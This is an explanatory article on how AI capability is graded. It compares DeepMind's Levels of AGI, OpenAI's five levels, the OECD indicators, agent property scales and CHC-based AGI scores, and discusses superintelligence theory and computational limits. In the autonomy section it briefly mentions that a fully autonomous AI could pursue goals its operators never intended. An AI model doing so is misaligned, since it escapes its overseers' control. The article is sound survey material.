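# Scales of AI Capability and the Limits of Intelligence

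## What does it mean to grade the capability of an AI system?

Grading the capability of an AI system means placing it on a scale according to how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks. Researchers and companies have proposed many such scales. Some have a few named levels that begin with chatbots and end far above any human, while others give each system a number. Two common reference points are artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), a general system far above human level in virtually all domains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the terms in roughly this way, though other writers set the bar for AGI higher or lower. Extending a scale upward also raises the question of how far it can go, and whether physics, mathematics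 or cost would limit it.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Most of the systems that people now want to grade are large language models or programs built around one. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn input text into a prediction. Developers build a language model in two main stages.

In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that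 would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes rules of grammar or chemistry into the network, but it has to learn some chemistry to predict chemistry textbooks well, and internet text implicitly contains a very broad range of tasks.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks instead of predicting existing text. For example, it produces many answers to a programming problem, and an automatic check or a second model that stands in for human judges gives each answer a reward. Training then makes outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and works through long problems step by step. Performance also depends on how much computation the operator uses while the model is answering, so a grade applies to a model run in a particular way.

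In neither stage does anyone draw up a list of the abilities that the finished model will have. Developers find out by testing.

### Benchmarks, and narrow and general systems

The usual test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of labelled photographs, and a system's score depends on how often it names the object correctly. Because the tasks stay the same, a benchmark allows comparisons across years. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match the 2012 ImageNet score of AlexNet, an early deep neural network, has since fallen by about a factor of three per year.

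Benchmarks, however, stop separating the best systems once those systems score close to the maximum. A high score may also mean less than it seems to. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) points to test questions that leak into the training data, systems that fit the test too closely, and real-world data that differ from the test data. Such scores lack what the paper calls external validity, meaning that a measurement corresponds to the real-world thing it is supposed to capture. The paper's larger aim is to persuade researchers to stop pursuing AGI as a goal, but one can accept its point about benchmarks without accepting that conclusion.

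An AI system's breadth is separate from its performance. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are narrow systems, each superhuman in one domain. No improvement at Go would turn AlphaGo into an ASI. Language models are far more general, but their abilities are uneven, well above people's on some tasks and below them on others. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because today's models are superhuman in many respects and lack only the breadth required for AGI. A system therefore does not reach "human level" on all tasks at once. For this reason, some schemes, including Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, grade performance and generality separately.

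Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality used in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can perform, the capacity to learn any task rather than perform many predefined ones, and success on data that was not used in training. A model that passes a hundred different examinations but cannot learn an unfamiliar job by doing it is general in the first sense but not the second.

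### Order and distance

House numbers form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. Number 30 is further along the street than number 10, and number 50 is further than number 30, but the distance from 10 to 30 may differ from the distance from 30 to 50. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Twenty degrees is still not twice as hot as ten, because the zero is a convention. Both examples appear in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which reproduces a classification of scales by the psychologist S. S. Stevens.

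A scheme of AI levels is normally ordinal, meaning that it ranks systems without measuring the distance between them. A ranking is enough for many purposes, such as deciding that systems above a certain level need extra safeguards, but it is not enough for a forecast. Suppose the best system scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years. A straight line gives 40 for the fourth. But if only the order of the scores has meaning, we can square every score without losing information, and the series becomes 100, 400, 900. Adding the latest step, 500, gives a forecast of 1,400, which corresponds to 37.4 on the original scale. Other relabellings that keep the order could put the forecast almost anywhere above 30. An interval scale avoids this problem because the only changes it permits are multiplying by a constant and adding another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a straight-line forecast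 made after such a change corresponds to the same level as before.

The designer of a level scheme also cannot simply declare the steps equal. *Basic Measurement Theory* treats whether a scale is an interval scale as a question with a definite mathematical answer that does not depend on the experimenter's preference.

The problem affects a major forecasting dispute in the field. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold per year, but they leave open whether capability will grow linearly, exponentially, or somewhere in between as a result. Describing capability growth as linear or exponential only makes sense on a scale whose steps have a fixed size.

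### Grades above the human level

The idea of a machine above human level is much older than language models. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He was more accurate about the design. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) predicted "vast artificial neural circuitry" when computers had nothing like it on that scale.

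Good's definition sets a single threshold. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replaced it with three grades:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The definitions of AI and AI+ require only that systems can be ranked. The definition of AI++ also requires comparing two distances, from mouse to human and from human to machine, but an ordinal scale does not measure distances. Chalmers assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, and concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. Chalmers replies that only measures close to our intuitive sense of intelligence are of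 interest. This is reasonable, but intuitions about how far a human is beyond a mouse are not very precise.

An intelligence explosion also depends on the size of the steps. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10% gain in intelligence lets a machine build a successor only 5% better, which builds one 2.5% better, and so on. Even over endless generations, those gains compound to only about 21%, so every machine improves on the last but none becomes superintelligent.

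Chalmers offers a version of the argument that does not assume intelligence is a single quantity. It requires only a specific capacity, such as programming ability, that helps to create systems with more of that capacity, and a second capacity that people care about and that increases with the first. Which capacities increase together in machines is an empirical question.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies superintelligence by kind instead of level. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals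 cannot. Bostrom holds that any of the three could eventually build the others, so all three could indirectly achieve the same things.

Speed is easier to put on a scale than quality. The same summary gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, and ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one, but it is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean. In 1993, Vinge made a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs fast, and "strong superhumanity", which is more than speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight. Chalmers goes further and stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence. A human-level mind running a million times faster is therefore a superintelligence under Bostrom's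 classification but plain AI under Chalmers's.

### Four questions about what is possible

Claims about what a superintelligence at the top of the scale could do often conflate four questions: whether something is logically possible, whether it is computable, whether it is physically possible, and whether anyone could achieve it with the resources available. Perfect play in chess illustrates the differences.

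A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Shannon (1950) explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that, because chess involves no chance during play and both players see the whole board, every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. So perfect play exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

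An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, like the procedure for long division. A problem is computable if some algorithm solves every case of it and always stops, however long that takes. Some problems with definite answers are not computable. Every computer program, on a given input, either stops eventually or runs forever, but no algorithm can correctly decide which for every program and input. Chess is computable, and Shannon described an algorithm for it. The algorithm lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. The list is finite if the game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The algorithm marks each final position as a win, loss or draw for White, then works backward until it has marked the opening position. A position with White to move is a win for White if at least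 one move leads to a position won for White. It is a draw if no move does that but at least one leads to a draw, and otherwise it is a loss. Positions with Black to move work the same way with the colours reversed.

Whether physics permits the calculation depends on the method. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 continuations, and forty such pairs give 10^120 games. He wrote that a machine checking one game per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the arithmetic actually gives more than 10^106. Even if each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could check a billion games per second, checking them all would take more than 10^23 years. A table with the correct move for each position would be enough for perfect play, and it would have far fewer entries because many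 games pass through the same position. Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10^43, and later counts are about fifty times higher. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so the table's size alone does not obviously put it beyond the laws of physics.

Perfect chess is computable, but nobody has the resources to compute it. Shannon called a complete table for the game unfeasible, and complete tables today cover only endgames with up to seven pieces, including kings. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time and memory it requires are available in practice. Complexity theory is the study of how those requirements grow with the size of the problem.

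As a practical method for computer chess, Shannon proposed looking a few moves ahead and estimating the resulting positions with a rough formula that counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. Programs that refined this approach with better estimates and more selective search came to beat the best human players without solving the game. So even when a perfect answer is out of reach, a machine may still be able to do much better than people. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about complexity limits in general, since many of them are worst-case bounds and approximate solutions often do well with far less computation.

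The opposite mistake is to assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will achieve anything that no physical or mathematical law forbids. Genewein and colleagues set out limits on ASI that range from the speed of light to the halting problem (the question of which programs eventually stop). They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from these limits whether an ASI could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain.

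## How do DeepMind's Levels of AGI work?

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI grade an AI system by how many people it outperforms on individual tasks and how wide a range of tasks it does this for. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced the scheme in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, which the International Conference on Machine Learning published in 2024.

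Morris and colleagues started from nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas. These ranged from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, to OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Another, popularised by Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, point out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people it means, though their own scheme only partly settles either question.

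### Six principles

From the review, Morris and colleagues drew six principles that they think any definition of AGI should meet.

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. It is easier to measure what a machine can do than whether it thinks, and what it can do matters more for its effects on the world. A requirement of consciousness would also be impractical, because scientists do not agree on how to detect consciousness in a machine.
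2. Require both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could attempt such a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not enough if a model can do mathematics or write code but often gets it wrong.
3. Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Robotics lagged behind other abilities in 2023, and they treat a body as something that adds to generality without being a precondition for it. Metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, are a precondition, because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use.
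4. Judge potential, not deployment. If the definition required AI to have actually replaced workers, it would depend on law, ethics and public acceptance as well as on the technology.
5. Choose tasks with ecological validity, meaning tasks that match what people value in real life, including socially and artistically. Tests that are easy to score automatically may miss those skills.
6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint. The model is the standard scale for self-driving cars, which made it easier to discuss policy and progress clearly. Each level can have its own tests and its own list of risks.

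### Two axes and six levels

The scheme has two grades of generality, narrow and general, and a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Performance has six levels, and levels 2 to 4 are defined by percentiles of "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, for example, the comparison group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

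The table includes the examples that Morris and colleagues gave in 2023. These placements are now history, and even then they were approximate.

| Level | Condition | Narrow systems, 2023 | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
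| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional, originally Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | None; such a system would be an ASI |

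Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore classed the models as Emerging AGI overall.

This scheme uses "AGI" unusually broadly, for every general AI system from level 1 up, including systems far below the median human. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for most earlier definitions, and Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for that level. But in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base DeepMind's safety planning on Exceptional AGI, which they think could plausibly arrive before the end of the decade. DeepMind's forecasts of "AGI" can therefore refer to levels two steps apart.

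### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. To find it, we can sort the system's percentile scores from highest to lowest. If "most" means a share *q* of *n* tasks, we take the score at position *qn*, rounding *qn* up to a whole number. The system gets the highest level whose threshold that score meets.

Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on eight of ten tasks and at the 30th on the other two.

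| Meaning of "most tasks" | Deciding score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Fifth highest: 95th percentile | Expert |
| Eight in ten | Eighth highest: 95th percentile | Expert |
| All | Lowest: 30th percentile | Emerging |

The last row assumes that someone at the 30th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person. The system stays at Expert up to a requirement of eight in ten tasks, then drops two levels to Emerging at nine in ten, skipping Competent.

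Morris and colleagues do not fix the share of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be "a very high percentage". It would probably be less than 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite failing at some tasks. Their example of a possible threshold, 90%, would make our system Emerging. But they also write that, for practical purposes, a system that passes most of a good benchmark at some level can count as having reached that level, which would make ours Expert.

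The result also depends on how testers divide the tasks. If they split each of the two weak tasks into four, and the system is at the 30th percentile on all the parts, it is strong on only eight of sixteen tasks. Under the eight-in-ten rule, it falls from Expert to Emerging, although its abilities have not changed.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, lean towards the stricter reading, describing a level of AGI as a floor of general capability with spikes of higher ability above it. On this view, our system has an Emerging floor and eight Expert spikes. They expect models with an Emerging floor to have less effect on society, even if they are strong in some areas. But they also think a very uneven system could transform parts of society long before its floor is high, so the floor alone is a poor guide to impact.

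They therefore propose a second measure, the jaggedness index. The calculation begins by converting each result into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the system's score and the human average (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread). The index *J* is the standard deviation of the system's own z-scores:

*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)²]

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *zᵢ* is the z-score on task *i*, and *z̄* is the average z-score. If human scores follow a bell curve, the 95th percentile is a z-score of 1.64 and the 30th is −0.52. Our system then has an average of 1.21 and a *J* of 0.87. An even system with the same average would be at about the 89th percentile on every task, with a *J* of zero. It would be Competent on all three readings of "most tasks", below our uneven system on two of them and above it on the third.

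### Why autonomy has its own scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from 0 to 5, according to how people and the AI share the work, whereas OpenAI's charter makes high autonomy part of the definition of AGI. At level 0 people do everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when someone asks. At level 3 people and the AI collaborate as equals. At level 4 the AI leads and people guide it or do some sub-tasks, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

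"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale because greater capability makes more autonomy possible but does not require anyone to grant it. Even when fully self-driving cars are available, people may drive themselves to learn, to take a driving test, for pleasure, or because bad weather makes the sensors unreliable. The two scales also contribute differently to risk. An AI used as a tool may cause people to lose skills, while a fully autonomous one could pursue goals its operators never intended.

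*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) supports rating autonomy separately from generality. On its own five-point scales, Waymo's self-driving cars get 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. A single ranking could not show that Waymo's cars are more autonomous but less general than ChatGPT-3.5.

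Morris and colleagues predicted which capability levels would make each degree of autonomy practical. They thought fully autonomous agents would probably need Exceptional AGI or ASI, but allowed that a system with uneven abilities might handle more autonomy on tasks that suit its strengths. A 2026 example fits that exception. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI work in which AI autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

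### Who are the skilled adults?

The choice of comparison group can change a grade by two levels. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 adults can program, and that a system outperforms 40 of those 100 and everyone who cannot program. The system is at the 94th percentile of all adults, which would make it Expert. But the scheme compares it only with adults who can program, and among them it is at the 40th percentile, which is below Competent. If "skilled" meant professional programmers, the system would probably rank lower still.

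Morris and colleagues did not always follow their own rule. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images were better than most people could draw, but the rule requires a comparison with people who can draw.

DeepMind researchers have since proposed other comparison groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Morris and Legg also co-wrote, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The sample is meant to cover the range of human ability while including knowledge that people usually gain through schooling and adult life. It makes sense for the paper's tests of basic abilities like memory and attention, but it would be a poor standard for programming or surgery, which the median member probably cannot do at all. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues allow a sample of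 either all adults or experts, and suggest experts for practical skills that affect safety or the economy.

Whichever group researchers choose, they need to test enough people. A random sample must contain about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including even one from the top 1%. The top level is even harder to test for, because nobody can test all humans. Burnell and colleagues say that it is hard to put an error range on the highest score in a sample, and that even a system at the 99th percentile on everything would need further scrutiny.

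Expert studies are usually much smaller. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best attempt as its expert baseline. If only two people attempt a task, the better attempt is on average at about the 67th percentile of experienced researchers, so beating it does not establish that a system is at the 90th percentile.

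Many benchmarks have no human results. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test AI models on images and text, and found human baselines for only 49. One of those reports stated a time limit for the human participants, and one gave the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, tells developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline and what qualifications they had. Without those details, readers cannot tell what "expert level" means.

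### Which tasks count?

Morris and colleagues described what a benchmark should cover but did not propose one. They wanted it to test language, mathematics, logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and learning, and to keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. They leaned towards including dangerous abilities such as deception and advanced biochemistry, because most of these also have beneficial uses. They left open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If one of our example system's two weak tasks is learning new skills, the system might not qualify as general at any level, however well it does on the other eight tasks.

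Burnell and colleagues later supplied part of the answer. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and self-control
- problem solving
- social cognition

Testers would give people and AI systems the same tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks private to prevent leaks, and report a percentile for each faculty instead of one overall level. A system below the human median on even one faculty would count as having a significant cognitive weakness.

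This plan is much clearer, but the problem of "most tasks" recurs within each faculty. The simplest way to score a faculty is to combine its task results, which can hide a serious failure on one task. Tests that isolate attention or memory are also less like the real-world tasks that Morris and colleagues wanted. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how a weakness in one faculty affects practical work, and they recommend also testing systems in their intended uses. They present profiles of three hypothetical systems, but no results for real ones.

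Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a different objection, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats: generality comes in degrees, so a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too crude. A system that does well on four unrelated kinds of task out of ten fits neither category well. Their alternative scale runs from mastering a single task to mastering every human cognitive task.

### What if people use AI too?

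In 2023 Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in the comparison should have tools, including AI tools, and suggested that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it is more informative to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology than with one who doesn't, because the assisted driver is the realistic alternative. Burnell and colleagues say that people should have at least the same tools as the AI. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues compare a model with unaided people and acknowledge that this is a simplification.

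Letting the comparison group use AI makes the levels unstable. The group's performance improves whenever AI does, so a system can drop a level without changing. If people in the group can use the system being tested, they can copy its answers. Unless speed counts, the system can then never outperform all of them, so no widely available system could reach level 5.

Comparing AI with unaided people avoids this problem, but researchers cannot easily be sure that participants are unaided. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of participants in an online task used language models after being asked not to. *TasteVal* gave its experts an AI model to write their code but required them to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI help.

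### Above the best human

A percentile measures what share of people a system outperforms, but not by how much. A system slightly better than the best human and one vastly better are therefore both at level 5. Stockfish has become considerably stronger since 2023, but its level cannot rise because it was already at level 5, the highest.

The steps below the top are also unequal. If human scores follow a bell curve, the thresholds for levels 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1.28 and 2.33 standard deviations above the average of skilled adults. The best of a million people would score about 4.75 standard deviations above it, so the step from Exceptional to Superhuman would be about as large as the previous two combined. But real scores may not follow a bell curve that far out.

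Morris and colleagues suggest that superhuman systems may do things that no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. This adds new kinds of task to level 5, but they don't divide the level into grades, so it doesn't measure how far above the human range a system is.

The z-scores in the 2026 paper do measure distance from the human average. In an illustration, Morris and colleagues use a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5 for the AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%. The human average was 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its z-score is −1.02. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 on the AIME and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1, and the jaggedness index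 fell from 1.50 to 0.91. However, Morris and colleagues describe only the mathematics baseline as expert, so some of the apparent unevenness may come from differences between the two human groups.

Z-scores could in principle continue far above the human range, but Morris and colleagues cap them, at 3 in their example. Without a cap, one extreme strength could dominate the index, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score. They concede that the cap is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th human percentile. That would again give every system above that percentile the same score. In their illustration, even perfect scores fall below the cap, with z-scores of only 2.50 on the mathematics competition and 1.57 on the puzzles.

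## What other level schemes have been proposed, and what does each count?

The Levels of AGI rate a system by how many people it outperforms. Other schemes rate a system by the roles it could fill, its results on tests of human mental abilities, how little supervision it needs, or how much of AI research it could take over.

The simplest scheme has three levels: narrow AI, AGI and ASI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single function at human level or better, and reports that most experts still put ChatGPT at that level. Morris and colleagues, however, classed ChatGPT as a general system in 2023. Because the scheme has only one level below AGI, it puts a chess program and a model that writes both essays and software at the same level, and so misses most of the progress of the past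 few years.

### Roles: OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five levels for tracking the company's progress:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf
4. Innovators, which can help with invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization

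Each level names a role, which makes the ladder easy to explain, but the levels have no pass marks. For example, the ladder doesn't specify how many problems a reasoner must solve or how hard they must be. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, objects that ladders of this type are descriptive and lack measurable conditions.

The order of the roles is also an assumption. A program that searches for new mathematical constructions might contribute to an invention without being able to hold a conversation, and the ladder has no rule for whether to place it at level 4 or at no level. A developer might reach level 5, the top of the ladder, by running thousands of copies of an agent together, without improving any single copy. Groups of people already do the work of organizations, so a system could also reach level 5 without being an ASI.

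### Profiles: the OECD and the agent scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI separately on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and object handling, and give no overall grade. Each ability has five levels, and level 5 is equivalent to human ability. The OECD placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on all nine. These ratings describe the state of the field, so the best systems for language and for object handling may be different. Unlike the Levels of AGI, the indicators include physical skills.

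In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade individual AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with limited human control. They grade each agent from 0 to 5 on four properties, and they also don't combine the grades into a total.

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
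| 1 | Automates one task | Minor effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Automates several tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Minor effects through people, or substantial ones in a simulation | One goal that takes a complex series of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions | Minor physical effects, substantial ones through people, or near-total control of a simulation | Splits a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
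| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effects, or near-total control through people | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Near-total control of a physical environment | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive domains |

Efficacy is an agent's power to change its surroundings. Its grade depends on how large the agent's effects are and where they happen. A small effect in the physical world gets the same grade as complete control of a simulation, because people cannot simply reset the physical world.

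AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. It plays Go better than almost anyone, but none of the four scales compares an agent's skill with people's. In the same order, Waymo's self-driving cars get 4, 4, 4 and 2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it can use tools, so neither ranks above the other overall.

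Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. For example, connecting an AI financial adviser to a trading account raises its efficacy without further training. They therefore grade a system as deployed, whereas Morris and colleagues wanted to grade its potential.

### Ten mental abilities, added up

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) calculate a total score in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A score of 100% requires mastery of everything tested, so the bar is higher than the definition suggests and above the level of the median human.

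The tests come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that divides it into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. Psychologists built the model using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each counting for 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
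|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

One retrieval test is a question about the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned there, so a system that describes the strategy has made it up. Both models scored zero on this part of retrieval because they often invented facts.

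*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals. The paper's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. O'Neill and colleagues were still citing those scores in 2026, and they now serve as a historical baseline.

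AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a companion article, called GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI". But the points don't all represent the same amount of progress. A third of the 30 points gained since GPT-4 came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks, and none came from long-term memory storage. The pace up to 57% is therefore a poor guide to how long the remaining 43 points will take.

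The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system with a total of 90% could still have no long-term memory, which would severely limit it, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of ability scores alongside the total.

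Developers can partly hide this weakness by giving a model a very long context window, the text it can take in at once, and putting everything it needs to remember there. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the scheme highly for specifying the comparison group, but finds that the scheme doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system could score 100% without starting any task on its own.

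### Multiplying instead of adding

A geometric mean multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0.01 on the tenth:

Arithmetic mean: (9 × 0.9 + 0.01) / 10 = 0.81  
Geometric mean: (0.9⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) = 0.57

The weak score lowers the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean because the geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores, and 0.9 is ninety times 0.01. Doubling the weak score to 0.02 adds only 0.001 to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean by 7%. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

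Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied this to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, arguing that strength in one ability should not make up for failure in another essential one. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 0%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% (the total in the figures Fourati used) to 16%.

Strictly, GPT-5 should also get zero, because it scored zero on memory storage. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with, in effect, one millionth of full marks. The 16% depends heavily on that choice, since using one thousandth instead would have given about 31%. Fourati prefers to average over a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to one harsher than the geometric, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. As support, he notes that GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated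 tests don't measure the same thing.

A geometric mean is still a reasonable choice if the abilities depend on each other, as they do when a long project requires both reasoning and memory. It makes less sense if a system can do valuable work without one of them, as a deaf mathematician can without hearing.

### The Kardashev-style scale

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they can use. Chojecki borrows the idea of a long scale for AI, but scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy about the world, and economic throughput (work completed per unit of cost). The overall index is a weighted geometric mean of these scores, with a weight of 1.5 for self-revision, 0.5 for physical action and 1 for each of the others.

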